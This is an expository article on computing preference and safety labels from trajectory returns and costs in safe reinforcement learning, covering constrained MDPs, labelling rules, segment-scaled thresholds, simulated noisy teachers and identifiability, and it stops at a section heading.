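# Constructing Preference Labels from Trajectory Returns in Safe Reinforcement Learning

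## Safe reinforcement learning and learning from comparisons

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Safe reinforcement learning adds a second quantity, cost, which represents damage or rule-breaking, and limits how much of it the agent may accumulate. In a simulator, an engineer defines both quantities in code. For many real tasks nobody can define them well, so researchers have turned to comparisons. A person watches two stretches of behaviour and marks the better one, and a model learns reward or cost from many of these judgements. In many experiments, a program replaces the person and ranks the two stretches by their total reward or cost in the simulator. If the program uses both totals, it needs a rule for combining them or keeping them separate, and that rule limits what a model can learn from the labels.

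### The constrained problem

In one task from *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a collection of environments for safe reinforcement learning, a simulated robot on a flat floor has to reach a marked goal without driving through hazard zones. The state describes the situation at one moment, including the robot's speed and the locations of the goal and hazards. An action is the command the robot carries out at that moment. For Point, the simplest robot in the collection, an action is two numbers, one for pushing forwards or backwards and one for turning. A policy, π, gives the probability of each action in each state. Running the policy for one episode, here at most 1,000 steps, produces a sequence of states and actions called a trajectory, τ. A segment is a shorter stretch of a trajectory.

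Every step t also yields a reward r_t and a cost c_t. In the goal task the robot earns reward for getting nearer the goal and again for entering it, and it incurs cost in a hazard. Suppose each step inside a hazard costs 1. The return and the cumulative cost of a trajectory are then

R(τ) = Σ r_t  and  C(τ) = Σ c_t.

The cost threshold, d, is the largest cumulative cost the designer will accept. Ji and colleagues set it to 25 in their experiments, which on the assumption above allows 25 steps in hazards per episode. With these pieces the problem is a constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP:

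maximise E[R(τ)] over policies π, subject to E[C(τ)] ≤ d,

where E is the average over the trajectories that π produces. In words: among all the policies whose average cumulative cost stays at or below d, find the one with the highest average return. This is the form that Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use. Other authors discount, which means that they multiply the term for step t by γ^t, with γ a little below 1, so that later steps count for less. Agnihotri (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization*, also treats a version that limits the long-run average cost per step, for systems that never stop running.

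The constraint applies to a policy's average cost across episodes. A policy that spends no time in hazards in half its episodes and 40 steps in them in the other half has an average cost of 20, which meets a threshold of 25, even though half of its trajectories exceed that threshold. Because a label applies to a single trajectory or a pair of them, it may not agree with the constraint on the policy.

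Many algorithms solve a CMDP by adding a penalty for cost to the objective. The agent maximises E[R(τ)] − λ(E[C(τ)] − d), where d is the cost threshold and the Lagrange multiplier λ ≥ 0 is the penalty per unit of cost. After each batch of episodes, the training program measures the average cost C̄ and updates λ ← max(0, λ + η(C̄ − d)), where η is a small step size. If the robot has averaged 45 steps in hazards against a threshold of 25, and η is 0.01, λ rises by 0.2 and hazards are penalised more heavily in the next round. If the average drops to 15, λ falls by 0.1 and the robot can take slightly more risk to gain reward. Liu and colleagues contrast this with a fixed coefficient on cost, which does not change however risky the policy becomes.

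The method is a standard baseline, but it is somewhat sensitive to its settings. According to Ji and colleagues, a high starting value of λ makes early exploration safer but can stop the robot from learning the task, while a low one delays the search for safe behaviour (their single-agent experiments start at 0.001). Too large a step size makes λ oscillate. Agnihotri also lists weak constraint satisfaction and oscillation among the common faults of Lagrangian methods. When Ji and colleagues tested the Point robot on the easier goal task, PPO, a widely used algorithm that ignores cost, reached an average return of 26.3 at a cost of 48.2. Adding a Lagrange multiplier to PPO cut the return by more than half, and the cost was still 37.6, well over the limit of 25. The same multiplier on TRPO, a related algorithm, gave a return of 19.0 at a cost of 22.9.

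Because thresholds differ between experiments, researchers usually report normalised cost, which is cumulative cost divided by the threshold. The three figures above become 1.93, 1.50 and 0.91, and only the last counts as safe. When the threshold is zero, Liu and colleagues add a small positive constant to both the cost and the threshold to avoid dividing by zero.

### Test environments and datasets

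Three suites of simulated tasks recur in this literature. Safety-Gymnasium, the largest of them in the datasets described below, runs on the MuJoCo physics simulator. Its navigation tasks reward progress and completion in reaching goals (Goal), pressing the highlighted button (Button) or pushing a box to a target (Push). The robot incurs cost by entering hazards, touching or displacing fragile vases, or hitting pillars. In Circle, the robot earns the most reward by moving fast along a circle, but part of that circle lies outside two boundary lines, and each step beyond them adds a cost of 1. In the Velocity tasks, simulated bodies such as an ant or a humanoid earn more reward by moving faster, but each step above a speed limit adds a cost of 1. The designers have set reward directly against cost in Circle and the Velocity tasks. Without a cost constraint, PPO reaches a normalised cost of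 about 38 on the Ant velocity task.

Bullet Safety Gym, like Safety-Gymnasium, descends from OpenAI's Safety Gym. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities*, describe it as a variant of Safety Gym with a different physics engine and more robots and tasks. Researchers mostly use its Run and Circle tasks, with a ball, a car, a drone or an ant. Its Circle task defines reward and cost in nearly the same way as Safety-Gymnasium's, yet Liu and colleagues found that algorithms that could stay within the cost limit in Bullet's version often could not in Safety-Gymnasium's. They attribute this to Bullet's shorter episodes, which is plausible, though they did not test episode length separately. The difference is a reason to check whether a result from one suite holds in another.

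MetaDrive is a driving simulator in which a car drives through traffic on varied roads. The car incurs cost for collisions, leaving the road and speeding.

Liu and colleagues gathered trajectories from all three suites into DSRL, a benchmark for offline learning, where the agent learns from a fixed dataset without interacting with the environment. It covers 38 tasks (21 from Safety-Gymnasium, 8 from Bullet Safety Gym, 9 from MetaDrive) and holds a little over 75,000 trajectories. To get a wide range of behaviour, they trained several safe reinforcement learning algorithms on each task under many thresholds, pooled the results, and discarded trajectories that clustered at similar combinations of return and cost. They evaluated each method at three thresholds per task, which were 20, 40 and 80 in Safety-Gymnasium and 10, 20 and 40 in the other two suites.

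DSRL records the reward and cost of every step, so a researcher can compute R(τ) and C(τ) for any trajectory and label any pair without running the simulator. This makes the collection convenient for studying preference labels. One of the baselines already uses a simple label of this sort, which marks whether a trajectory's cumulative cost is over the threshold. The baseline is behaviour cloning, which trains a policy to copy the actions in the data. When Liu and colleagues trained it on all the trajectories, it reached an average normalised cost of 3.03 on the Safety-Gymnasium tasks. When they first removed the trajectories over the threshold, the average cost fell to 0.75, which is under the limit, but the normalised reward also fell, from 0.46 to 0.34.

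A trajectory's total return and cost can reflect luck as well as skill. Goal, Button and Push place their objects at random, and Liu and colleagues point out that a lucky layout can leave the robot a clear path to the goal, so the dataset contains trajectories with high return and no cost that owe little to skill. Ranking by totals will still favour these trajectories. That should do little harm to a model that only has to learn which states bring reward or cost, but it could mislead a method that treats the label as a judgement of the policy.

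### From comparisons to a reward or cost model

Later research on learning rewards from comparisons builds on *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* by Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017). Earlier systems, which predate the use of deep learning for this purpose, had learned rewards from comparisons on small problems, often with hand-made features and sometimes by comparing whole trajectories. Christiano and colleagues showed people pairs of clips one to two seconds long, from Atari games and simulated robots, and asked which was better. A neural network learned a reward function from the answers while the agent trained on that network's output instead of the game's or simulator's own reward.

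The link between answers and rewards is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952 for turning pairwise contests into scores. Write R̂(τ) for the sum of the model's estimated rewards along τ. The probability that a judge prefers τ₁ to τ₂ is

P(τ₁ ≻ τ₂) = exp R̂(τ₁) / (exp R̂(τ₁) + exp R̂(τ₂)) = σ(R̂(τ₁) − R̂(τ₂)),

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is the logistic function. Only the difference between the two scores matters. Christiano and colleagues compare it to the Elo ratings of chess players, where a gap in points translates into a chance of winning. If τ₁ has an estimated return of 5 and τ₂ of 4, the probability of preferring τ₁ is σ(1), about 0.73.

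For cost the order flips, because less is better. Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, write

P(τ₁ ≻ τ₂) = σ(Ĉ(τ₂) − Ĉ(τ₁)),

with Ĉ(τ) the estimated cumulative cost. A trajectory with an estimated cost of 4 beats one with a cost of 5 with the same probability, 0.73.

Training adjusts the estimates until the probabilities fit the labels. Let μ be 1 if the label prefers τ₁, 0 if it prefers τ₂, and ½ for a tie. The cross-entropy loss for the pair is

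loss = −μ log P(τ₁ ≻ τ₂) − (1 − μ) log P(τ₂ ≻ τ₁),

and the program minimises its average or sum over all the pairs. In the example, a label that agrees with the model's guess of 0.73 gives a loss of 0.31, while a label that contradicts it gives 1.31, so the contradicting label pulls harder on the estimates. A tie pulls the two scores together. Nobody ever tells the model what reward a single step should have. It has to find step-by-step values whose sums reproduce the rankings.

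Christiano and colleagues adjusted the formula for human error by assuming a 10% chance that a judge answers at random. People sometimes choose the wrong clip even when the other is plainly better, and the unadjusted formula would give such mistakes almost no probability.

Separate labels for cost came later, partly from work on language models, where Safe RLHF (Dai and colleagues, 2023) collects separate judgements of helpfulness and harm. Li and colleagues also cite Reddy Chirra and colleagues (2024), who learn a binary cost function from feedback on trajectories or, in harder tasks, on single states. Li and colleagues' own method takes the reward as given and learns the cost from both comparisons of two trajectories by cost and safety labels that mark whether each trajectory satisfies C(τ) ≤ d. A comparison alone can show that one trajectory is worse than another, but not whether either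 is acceptable.

### Why researchers compute the labels

Human labels take time to collect. The contractors in the experiments by Christiano and colleagues needed three to five seconds for an average comparison, and a task took between several hundred and several thousand comparisons, for a total of 30 minutes to five hours. That is a modest amount of time for teaching one robot one behaviour, but a benchmark requires many more runs. Most algorithms in DSRL have to train from scratch at each of three thresholds, with three random seeds, on 38 tasks, which makes 342 runs. If every run used 700 fresh comparisons, about what Christiano and colleagues gave a simulated robot, one algorithm would need between 200 and 330 hours of a person's attention. Runs could share labels, but a researcher who varies the number of labels or the way of choosing pairs soon loses that saving.

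The other reason to use computed labels is that researchers can check the results against the true reward. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) note in *B-Pref*, a benchmark for learning from preferences, that nobody has access to the reward function in a person's head, so a reward learned from human labels can't be measured exactly against it. With a scripted teacher (a program that produces labels from the simulator's true reward), researchers can train an agent on the learned reward and then measure the true return it earns. Christiano and colleagues had already done this alongside their human experiments, using a program that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward and reported indifference when the totals were equal. In safe reinforcement learning, the same check applies to cost. An agent may look safe according to the cost model it trained on, and researchers can test whether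 it is by counting the steps it spends in hazards in the simulator.

Computing labels from returns is convenient, but it simulates a perfect teacher, which Lee and colleagues call unrealistic. In their tests, two leading algorithms that did fairly well with correct labels often did poorly once some of the labels were wrong. Still, results with computed labels are not necessarily an upper bound on what human labels can achieve. Christiano and colleagues found some tasks on which agents trained with human feedback did better than agents trained on the true reward, perhaps because people gave credit for useful intermediate steps that the true reward ignored.

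Agnihotri distinguishes explicit constraints, where the environment supplies a cost function and a threshold, from constraints that exist only in people's judgements. Researchers can use the first kind to simulate the second by hiding the known cost and threshold from the learner and giving it only computed comparisons or yes-or-no labels. With reward alone, there is hardly any choice in how to compute these labels, since the trajectory with the higher return is preferred, but adding cost makes a choice unavoidable. For example, one trajectory might have a return of 26 and a cost of 48, and another a return of 19 and a cost of 23, which are roughly the averages for PPO and the Lagrangian version of TRPO on the goal task. The first has the higher return, but the second has the lower cost and is the only one within the threshold of 25. The researcher has to decide whether to give such a pair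 two labels or one, and if one, which trajectory it should favour.

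## Rules for turning returns and costs into labels

The ranking rule is only one of several choices that decide what a computed label looks like. The usual procedure has seven steps:

1. Collect trajectories, either from a fixed dataset such as DSRL or from the agent as it trains.
2. Cut them into segments, or keep them whole.
3. Draw pairs.
4. Add up the true reward and the true cost of each item in the pair.
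5. Apply a rule to the totals.
6. To imitate a fallible person, turn close pairs into ties, discard some pairs, or reverse some labels.
7. Store the result together with the two items.

Lee and colleagues repeat steps 3 to 7 throughout training. Their program draws segments from everything the agent has done so far, 50 steps long for simulated walkers and 25 for robot arms, and supplies up to 2,000 labels for a walker and up to 20,000 for an arm. Gong, Varakantham and Kumar (2026), in *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback*, go through the steps once and label 10,000 random pairs of segments from DSRL. A DSRL task has about 2,000 trajectories on average, which form about two million pairs even before they are cut into segments. Any set of labels therefore covers only a small sample of the possible pairs, so it matters how the program chooses them.

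### The five rules

Ranking on return ignores cost:

τ₁ ≻ τ₂ if R(τ₁) > R(τ₂).

Gong and colleagues produce their preferences this way. *RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) starts from the same rule, then reverses some labels to test a method for handling label errors.

Ranking on cost ignores return, and the lower total wins:

τ₁ ≻ τ₂ if C(τ₁) < C(τ₂).

Weighted ranking combines the two totals in one score:

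τ₁ ≻ τ₂ if R(τ₁) − wC(τ₁) > R(τ₂) − wC(τ₂).

In the score R − wC, the scalarisation weight w is the amount of return R that cancels one unit of cost C. *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Mu, Luan and Jia, 2025) uses a more general version, which allows any number of objectives and requires non-negative weights that add up to 1. Dividing R − wC by 1 + w puts it in that form, with R and −C as the two objectives. For example, w = 2 becomes a weight of 1/3 on return and 2/3 on negative cost. The order of the scores doesn't change, because they are all divided by the same positive number.

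Threshold-first ranking uses the cost threshold d instead of a weight:

- if both trajectories cost at most d, the one with the higher return wins;
- if only one of them costs at most d, that one wins;
- if both cost more than d, the one with the lower cost wins.

The fifth rule marks a single trajectory and compares nothing. It produces a safety label ε:

ε(τ) = 1 if C(τ) ≤ d, and 0 otherwise.

Li and colleagues point out that a safety label can still be read as a comparison between τ and an imaginary trajectory whose cost is exactly d. If its estimated cost is fixed at zero, the Bradley–Terry formula gives the probability that τ is safe as σ(−Ĉ(τ)), so the same kind of model can learn from both sorts of label. The estimated cost Ĉ(τ) is then measured relative to the threshold d, and an estimate of 1 gives a 0.27 probability that τ is safe.

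Researchers can keep two kinds of label side by side. Gong and colleagues pair safety labels with preferences ranked on return, while Li and colleagues pair them with preferences ranked on cost. Weighted and threshold-first ranking squeeze both totals into one preference. (Some offline experiments use other schemes, such as one label for a whole set of trajectories or a single mark for "safe and preferred".)

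### Four trajectories under every rule

Suppose the threshold is 20, an episode lasts 1,000 steps, each step in a hazard costs 1, and the dataset holds four trajectories.

| Trajectory | Return R | Cost C | R − 0.5C | R − 2C | Safety label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 40 | 10 | −50 | 0 |
| 2 | 22 | 18 | 13 | −14 | 1 |
| 3 | 12 | 2 | 11 | 8 | 1 |
| 4 | 29 | 21 | 18.5 | −13 | 0 |

Four trajectories make six pairs. The next table gives the winner of each pair, with the complete order in the top row.

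| | Return | Cost | w = 0.5 | w = 2 | Threshold-first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order, best first | 1, 4, 2, 3 | 3, 2, 4, 1 | 4, 2, 3, 1 | 3, 4, 2, 1 | 2, 3, 4, 1 |
| 1 against 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 against 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 against 4 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 against 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 against 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 against 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 |

In this small dataset, higher return always comes with higher cost, so preferring the lower-cost trajectory reverses every label produced by preferring the higher-return one. Real data follow this pattern less strictly, but the Circle and Velocity tasks come close by design.

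Trajectory 1 ranks last under every rule that uses cost. If the program drew only the three pairs that include it, the labels would be the same whether they came from ranking on cost, from either weight, or from the threshold. The rules give different labels when a moderate gain in return comes with a moderate rise in cost.

Trajectory 2 has a return 10 higher and a cost 16 higher than trajectory 3, so under weighted ranking it ranks higher when w is below 10/16, or 0.625. Trajectory 4 has a return 17 higher and a cost 19 higher than trajectory 3, so it ranks higher than trajectory 3 when w is below 17/19, or about 0.89. Both break-even weights lie between 0.5 and 2, so raising w from 0.5 to 2 flips exactly these two labels. The PPO and TRPO pair from the goal task differs by 7 in return and 25 in cost, so its break-even weight is 7/25, or 0.28.

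Weighted ranking and threshold-first ranking disagree on trajectories 2 and 4. Trajectory 4 ranks higher under either weight, because its return is 7 higher and it spends only three more steps in a hazard. Trajectory 2 ranks higher under threshold-first ranking, because its cost of 18 is within the limit and trajectory 4's cost of 21 is over it. No single weight reproduces the whole threshold-first order, as the comparison of fixed weights and constraints will prove.

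A safety label uses the same threshold and carries no other information about cost. It separates trajectories 2 and 4, which differ by three steps in a hazard, but gives trajectories 4 and 1 the same label, although they differ by 19.

Labels that depend on the threshold also have to be recomputed when the threshold changes. If d rises from 20 to 25, trajectory 4 becomes safe and the threshold-first order changes to 4, 2, 3, 1, the same order that a weight of 0.5 gives. With DSRL's three thresholds per task, a researcher has to compute safety labels and threshold-first labels three times, but can reuse labels from the other rules. The effect of changing the threshold varies by task. Among the 20,000 segments that Gong and colleagues labelled for Bullet's ball-running task, the number labelled safe rose from 4,045 at a threshold of 10 to 8,010 at a threshold of 40. For the running drone, it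 rose only from 11,551 to 13,054.

### Short segments and scaled thresholds

A threshold for a whole episode is far too generous for a short segment. A robot could spend 20 of 64 steps in a hazard and still be under a limit of 20. Gong and colleagues therefore shrink the threshold in proportion to length:

d_H = d × H / T,

where H is the length of the segment and T the maximum length of a trajectory. With d = 20 and T = 1,000, a segment of 64 steps gets a limit of 1.28. Cost comes in whole steps, so one step in a hazard is safe and two are unsafe.

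Trajectory 3 shows how strict this rule is. Its total cost is 2, a tenth of the threshold. If both of the steps that incur this cost fall within one segment, that segment is labeled "unsafe", even though it comes from the safest trajectory in the dataset.

Gong and colleagues argue that the scaled limit is deliberately strict, because a policy that respects it in every segment must also respect the original threshold. That is correct, and rounding makes the limit stricter still. If no stretch of 64 steps may contain more than one step in a hazard, an episode of 1,000 steps can contain at most 16 such steps, rather than 20. But a trajectory within the original threshold can still contain segments over the scaled limit, and often will, because cost tends to come in bursts. A robot that drives across a hazard spends several steps inside it, and Li and colleagues note that one collision makes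 further collisions more likely soon afterwards.

Suppose trajectory 2 spends its 18 steps in hazards during a single crossing, and trajectory 4 does the same with its 21. If the program cuts both into consecutive segments so that each crossing falls inside one, each trajectory has one unsafe segment and the rest are safe. The two sets of safety labels match, even though only one trajectory meets the threshold. A scaled threshold turns a budget for the episode into a limit on the cost the robot may incur in a short time, and a policy trained on such labels may become more cautious than the original problem requires.

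The length of the segment then decides how many steps in a hazard are acceptable.

| Segment length | Scaled limit for d = 20, T = 1,000 | Most hazard steps a safe segment can have |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 32 | 0.64 | 0 |
| 50 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 64 | 1.28 | 1 |
| 128 | 2.56 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 20.00 | 20 |

Gong and colleagues trained their method, PreSa, on segments of 32, 64 and 128 steps from Bullet Safety Gym. On the seven tasks with results at all three lengths, the average normalised cost was 1.05, 0.91 and 0.90, respectively. The differences are small, and a longer segment also contains more behaviour for the learner to train on, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the scaled limit.

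Cutting has another consequence, which affects return as well as cost: anything that happens after the cut drops out of the total. A segment that ends one step before the robot enters a hazard costs nothing, and the cost falls in the next segment, which may never be part of the same comparison. A person watching the clip would probably see the collision coming. Gong and colleagues in fact assume that people judge a segment by regret, that is, by how far its actions fall short of the best ones available. In a simulator without randomness, and without discounting, the regret of a segment is lowest when

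R(segment) + V(last state) − V(first state)

is highest, where V is the best return still obtainable from a state. A segment in which the robot earns nothing but turns towards a clear route scores well on this measure and badly on return. Gong and colleagues rank on return anyway, because V is unknown until someone has solved the task. They justify this by noting that, where rewards are frequent, both measures lead to the same optimal policy. That holds for the policy, but individual pairs can still get opposite labels, and the risk is greatest for short segments, where the V terms can outweigh the return.

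Segments should also be equally long. Lee and colleagues never compare segments of different lengths. Ranking such segments on cost would favor short ones, because they leave less time for contact with a hazard. Whole trajectories have the same problem in tasks where an episode ends when the robot falls over.

### Discounting

Discounting can reverse a ranking on cost. At γ = 0.99, a step in a hazard at step 500 adds only about 0.007 to the discounted cost. Suppose trajectory 3 spends its first two steps in a hazard, and trajectory 2 spends 18 steps in one from step 500 onwards. Their discounted costs are 1.99 and 0.11, so trajectory 2 has the lower cost even though it spends nine times as many steps in hazards. The threshold needs converting too. A limit of 20 no longer means 20 steps, because even a robot that never leaves a hazard has a discounted cost of at most 100.

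Li and colleagues define cumulative cost with a discount factor γ, while Gong and colleagues set γ to 1 in their experiments. Either choice is valid, but labels computed with one γ don't describe a constraint stated with another. An agent trained on labels from discounted costs may also learn to delay contact with hazards instead of avoiding them.

### Scripted teachers that make mistakes

Lee and colleagues wrote six scripted teachers, one perfect and five that each depart from it in one way. Each teacher is given a pair of segments, a and b, with total rewards R_a and R_b. Their definitions use reward. The right-hand column replaces reward with negative cost, so the segment with the lower cost is preferred.

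| Teacher | Using reward | Using cost |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | a wins if R_a > R_b; otherwise b wins | a wins if C_a < C_b; otherwise b wins |
| Stochastic | a wins with probability σ(R_a − R_b) | a wins with probability σ(C_b − C_a) |
| Equal | tie if the totals differ by less than δ | tie if the costs differ by less than δ |
| Skip | no label if both totals are below δ | no label if both costs are above a limit |
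| Myopic | ranks on Σ 0.9^(H−t) r_t | ranks on Σ 0.9^(H−t) c_t |
| Mistake | the oracle's label, reversed with probability 0.1 | the same |

The stochastic teacher samples labels from the Bradley–Terry model, preferring segment a to segment b with probability σ(β(R_a − R_b)). At β = 0 the labels are random, and as β grows they approach the oracle's. Lee and colleagues set β to 1, but how much noise that produces depends on the units of reward. When the labels are based on cost, the teacher prefers the safer segment with probability 0.73 if it spends one fewer step in a hazard, and 0.98 if it spends four fewer. In a task where returns run into the thousands, the same β would make the teacher nearly perfect. Under weighted ranking, the probability also depends on how the weights are scaled. Trajectories 4 and 2 score −13 and −14 at w = 2, so the teacher prefers trajectory 4 with probability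 0.73. Rescaling the weights to 1/3 and 2/3 keeps the order but divides the gap by three, which lowers the probability to 0.58.

The mistake teacher gives the wrong label at a fixed rate, however large the gap between the two segments. Lee and colleagues set this rate at 10% in their main text. Their appendix gives 0, which is presumably a slip because it would make this teacher identical to the oracle. When labels are based on cost, the teacher prefers a segment with 60 steps in a hazard to one with none as often as it prefers a segment with one such step to one with none. People probably don't err like that about collisions they can see, so using this teacher may exaggerate the harm from blatant errors.

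The myopic teacher simulates a judge who mostly remembers the end of the segment. The last step has a weight of 1, and each earlier step has 0.9 times the weight of the one after it. In a segment of 50 steps, the last ten carry about 65% of the total weight. A segment that touches a hazard only at its last step has a weighted cost of 1. A segment with three consecutive steps in a hazard, the last of them 20 steps before the end, has a weighted cost of 0.33, so this teacher labels it safer. Discounting in the objective does the opposite and gives early steps the most weight.

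The skip teacher discards a pair when neither segment shows anything worth rewarding. Lee and colleagues scale its cut-off, and that of the equal teacher, to the agent's current ability:

δ = 0.1 × (H/T) × (average return of the current policy),

which is a tenth of what an average segment earns. Carried over to cost, the skip teacher discards pairs in which both segments are bad. Those are the only pairs from which a model could learn that 40 steps in a hazard are worse than 21. Gong and colleagues ran an experiment close to this. Before training PreSa, they removed every pair in which both segments were unsafe, and also every pair in which the segment with the higher return was unsafe. Over eight Bullet tasks, the average normalised reward fell from 0.41 to 0.05 and the average normalised cost rose from 0.81 to 1.77. They made both cuts at once, so it isn't clear which did the damage, but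 throwing away comparisons between unsafe segments is evidently not a harmless way to clean the data.

The algorithm printed by Lee and colleagues needs two changes before it can use negative cost in place of reward. First, the skip check has to be switched off. It discards a pair when both totals are below a cut-off, which is 0 for every teacher except the skip teacher. The check rarely matters in their tasks because rewards are mostly positive, but with negative cost, both totals are below 0 whenever both segments touch a hazard, so even the oracle discards the pair. Second, the average return used in the scaled cut-off has to be entered as a positive number. With negative cost, the average and therefore the cut-off are negative, and the equal teacher would never record a tie because the absolute difference between two costs cannot be below a negative number.

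### Ties between segments with no cost

With frequent, finely graded rewards, two segments almost never earn exactly the same total, but their costs often tie because cost counts whole steps and is often zero. Suppose 90% of segments contain no contact with a hazard, and the program draws 10,000 pairs at random. In about 8,100 pairs both segments have zero cost, and in about 1,800 only one does. Both segments touch a hazard in only about 100 pairs.

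Ranking on cost needs a rule for the 8,100 tied pairs. The oracle's formula prefers segment a only when a is strictly better, so it labels b the winner in every tie. If the program orders the segments randomly, these labels are pure noise. A well-fitted model should end up treating the segments as equal, but with limited data it may find patterns in the noise. A non-random order is worse. For example, a program that always put the more recent segment second would label recent behaviour as safer in thousands of pairs, whether or not it is.

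The equal teacher avoids this by recording ties. For segments of 64 steps and a policy with an average cost of 20, its cut-off is 0.1 × 0.064 × 20, or 0.128, so only exact ties count. The policy's average cost would have to exceed 156 before the teacher treated one step in a hazard as equal to none. Together, many recorded ties also teach the model that a wide range of ordinary behaviour has the same cost. If these pairs were discarded, the model could assign different costs to harmless segments. Lee and colleagues found that, with labels based on reward, agents on a hard task with a four-legged walker did better with the equal and skip teachers than with the oracle, so forcing a choice between nearly equal segments doesn't help with reward either.

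The problem arises when segments are ranked on cost alone. Under weighted or threshold-first ranking, two segments without cost are ranked on return, so the pair still gets a useful label, though the label doesn't indicate how bad a hazard is. Safety labels have no ties, but they can be very unbalanced. If 90% of segments have no cost, at least 90% of the labels are "safe". In data collected to cover a wide range of behaviour, most labels can instead be "unsafe". At a threshold of 10, about 80% of the ball-running segments that Gong and colleagues labelled were unsafe.

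Sampling pairs non-uniformly can reduce the number of ties. Lee and colleagues compared several sampling methods on the four-legged walker. Uniform sampling draws pairs at random. Uncertainty sampling draws a random batch and keeps the pairs with the least certain predicted outcomes, measured either by disagreement among several copies of the reward model or by how close one model's prediction is to 50%. Coverage sampling spreads the pairs as widely as possible over the states the agent has visited. Uncertainty sampling gave the highest returns, and coverage sampling was no better than uniform sampling.

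Agents trained on the uncertain pairs did better than those trained on random pairs, even though the uncertain pairs included more ties. Lee and colleagues suggest that uncertain pairs are more informative even when the answer is a tie. This is plausible for cost too, since a tie between a segment that passes close to a hazard and one far from it would help a model find the hazard's edge, but it is a conjecture because their tasks have no cost. A simpler remedy is to use the known cost totals to pick pairs in which at least one segment has some cost. This is easy in a simulator, but the totals are not known when the labels come from people.

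### Wrong labels

Errors in safety labels and errors in preferences have different effects. Gong and colleagues reversed 10%, 20% and 30% of the labels in four Bullet tasks, first the safety labels and then the preferences ranked on return. With 30% of the safety labels wrong, PreSa's normalised cost rose from 0.09 to 1.49 for the running ball and from 0.72 to 1.41 for the circling drone, both over the limit. Cost rose but stayed under the limit in a third task and fell slightly in the fourth. With 30% of the preferences wrong, cost stayed under the limit in all four tasks, but the circling drone's reward fell from 0.54 to 0.18. At least in PreSa, then, errors in safety labels mainly risk breaking the cost limit and errors in preferences mainly reduce reward, a separation that is lost when a rule combines return and cost into a single label.

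Software can correct for some of the errors. Lee and colleagues softened the labels by training the model toward a probability of 0.95 instead of 1, but this hardly helped against the mistake teacher. Cheng and colleagues compare each label with the reward model's own prediction, set aside labels that strongly contradict it, and reverse those that contradict it most. They tested this method on the mistake teacher because it does the most harm. Their labels rank reward only, and the method might be risky for cost because the first label that marks a new kind of hazard will also contradict the model's prediction and could be treated as a mistake.

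### What the stored label keeps

Each work stores its labels in a slightly different form. Take trajectories 2 and 4 at a threshold of 20.

| Work | What the record holds | Trajectories 2 and 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | both items; (1, 0), (0, 1) or (0.5, 0.5) | 2, 4, (0, 1), ranked on return |
| Mu and colleagues | both items; weights; 0, 0.5 or 1 | 2, 4, weights (2/3, 1/3), 1 |
| Li and colleagues | both items; two preference marks; two safety labels | 2, 4, 1, 0, safe, unsafe, ranked on cost |
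| Gong and colleagues | winner and its safety label; loser and its safety label | 4, unsafe, 2, safe, ranked on return |

The record that Gong and colleagues use lists the winner first, so it cannot represent a tie. That hardly matters for return but would be a serious limitation for cost. Mu and colleagues include the weights because changing them can reverse a pair's label. They define 0 as a preference for the first segment, but their formula gives 1 in that case. A program that mixed the two conventions would reverse every label except ties.

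None of these records includes the totals. When trajectories are ranked on return, trajectory 1 beats trajectory 4 by 1 point and trajectory 3 by 18, but both comparisons produce the same label. A researcher who also keeps R and C for each item, the segment length and the discount can recompute the labels for another weight or threshold without sampling new pairs.

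## Theory: what comparisons reveal about reward and cost

A stored label doesn't include the trajectory totals used to create it, so a cost model has to infer them from many comparisons. Even unlimited labels may not fully determine those totals. This matters more for cost than for reward because the agent has to keep its cost under a threshold.

### The missing constant

Because the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores, adding the same constant k to the estimated cost of every trajectory leaves the probability unchanged:

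σ((Ĉ(τ₂) + k) − (Ĉ(τ₁) + k)) = σ(Ĉ(τ₂) − Ĉ(τ₁)).

A model that gives two trajectories costs of 5 and 12 therefore fits the labels exactly as well as one that gives them 105 and 112. Adding a constant k to every trajectory's return does no harm, since every policy's average shifts by k and the best policy is still the best. Adding k to every trajectory's cost can change which policies look safe, because the averages shift but the threshold doesn't. For example, if two policies have average costs of 8 and 10 and the threshold is 9, only the first is safe. With k = −2 both look safe, and with k = 2 neither does.

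Segments of equal length leave the same gap, and it grows with the episode. If a model overstates the cost of every step by 0.02, each 64-step segment gains 1.28 and every comparison comes out as before, but an episode of 1,000 steps gains 20, the whole threshold in the example with four trajectories. (A constant per step can distort reward too. Where an episode ends when the robot falls over, a positive constant pays the robot for staying upright and a negative one pays it for falling.)

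*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows how far the ambiguity goes. If labels on complete trajectories follow the Bradley–Terry model with a known sharpness β, unlimited labels for each pair determine the return of every trajectory up to one shared constant. They determine the rewards of individual steps less precisely. A model can add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where Φ is any function of the state that takes the same value at every starting state. Along a trajectory, these additions cancel except for the starting term, which is the same for every trajectory. A cost model could thus add cost when the robot approaches a hazard and subtract part of it once the robot is inside, without changing any comparison.

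Comparisons between fragments of any length would determine the constant, because they include comparisons with an empty fragment, whose total is zero by definition. But the scripted teachers of Lee and colleagues compare only fragments of equal length, and it is hard to see how a person would compare a fragment with an empty one.

### Order without distance

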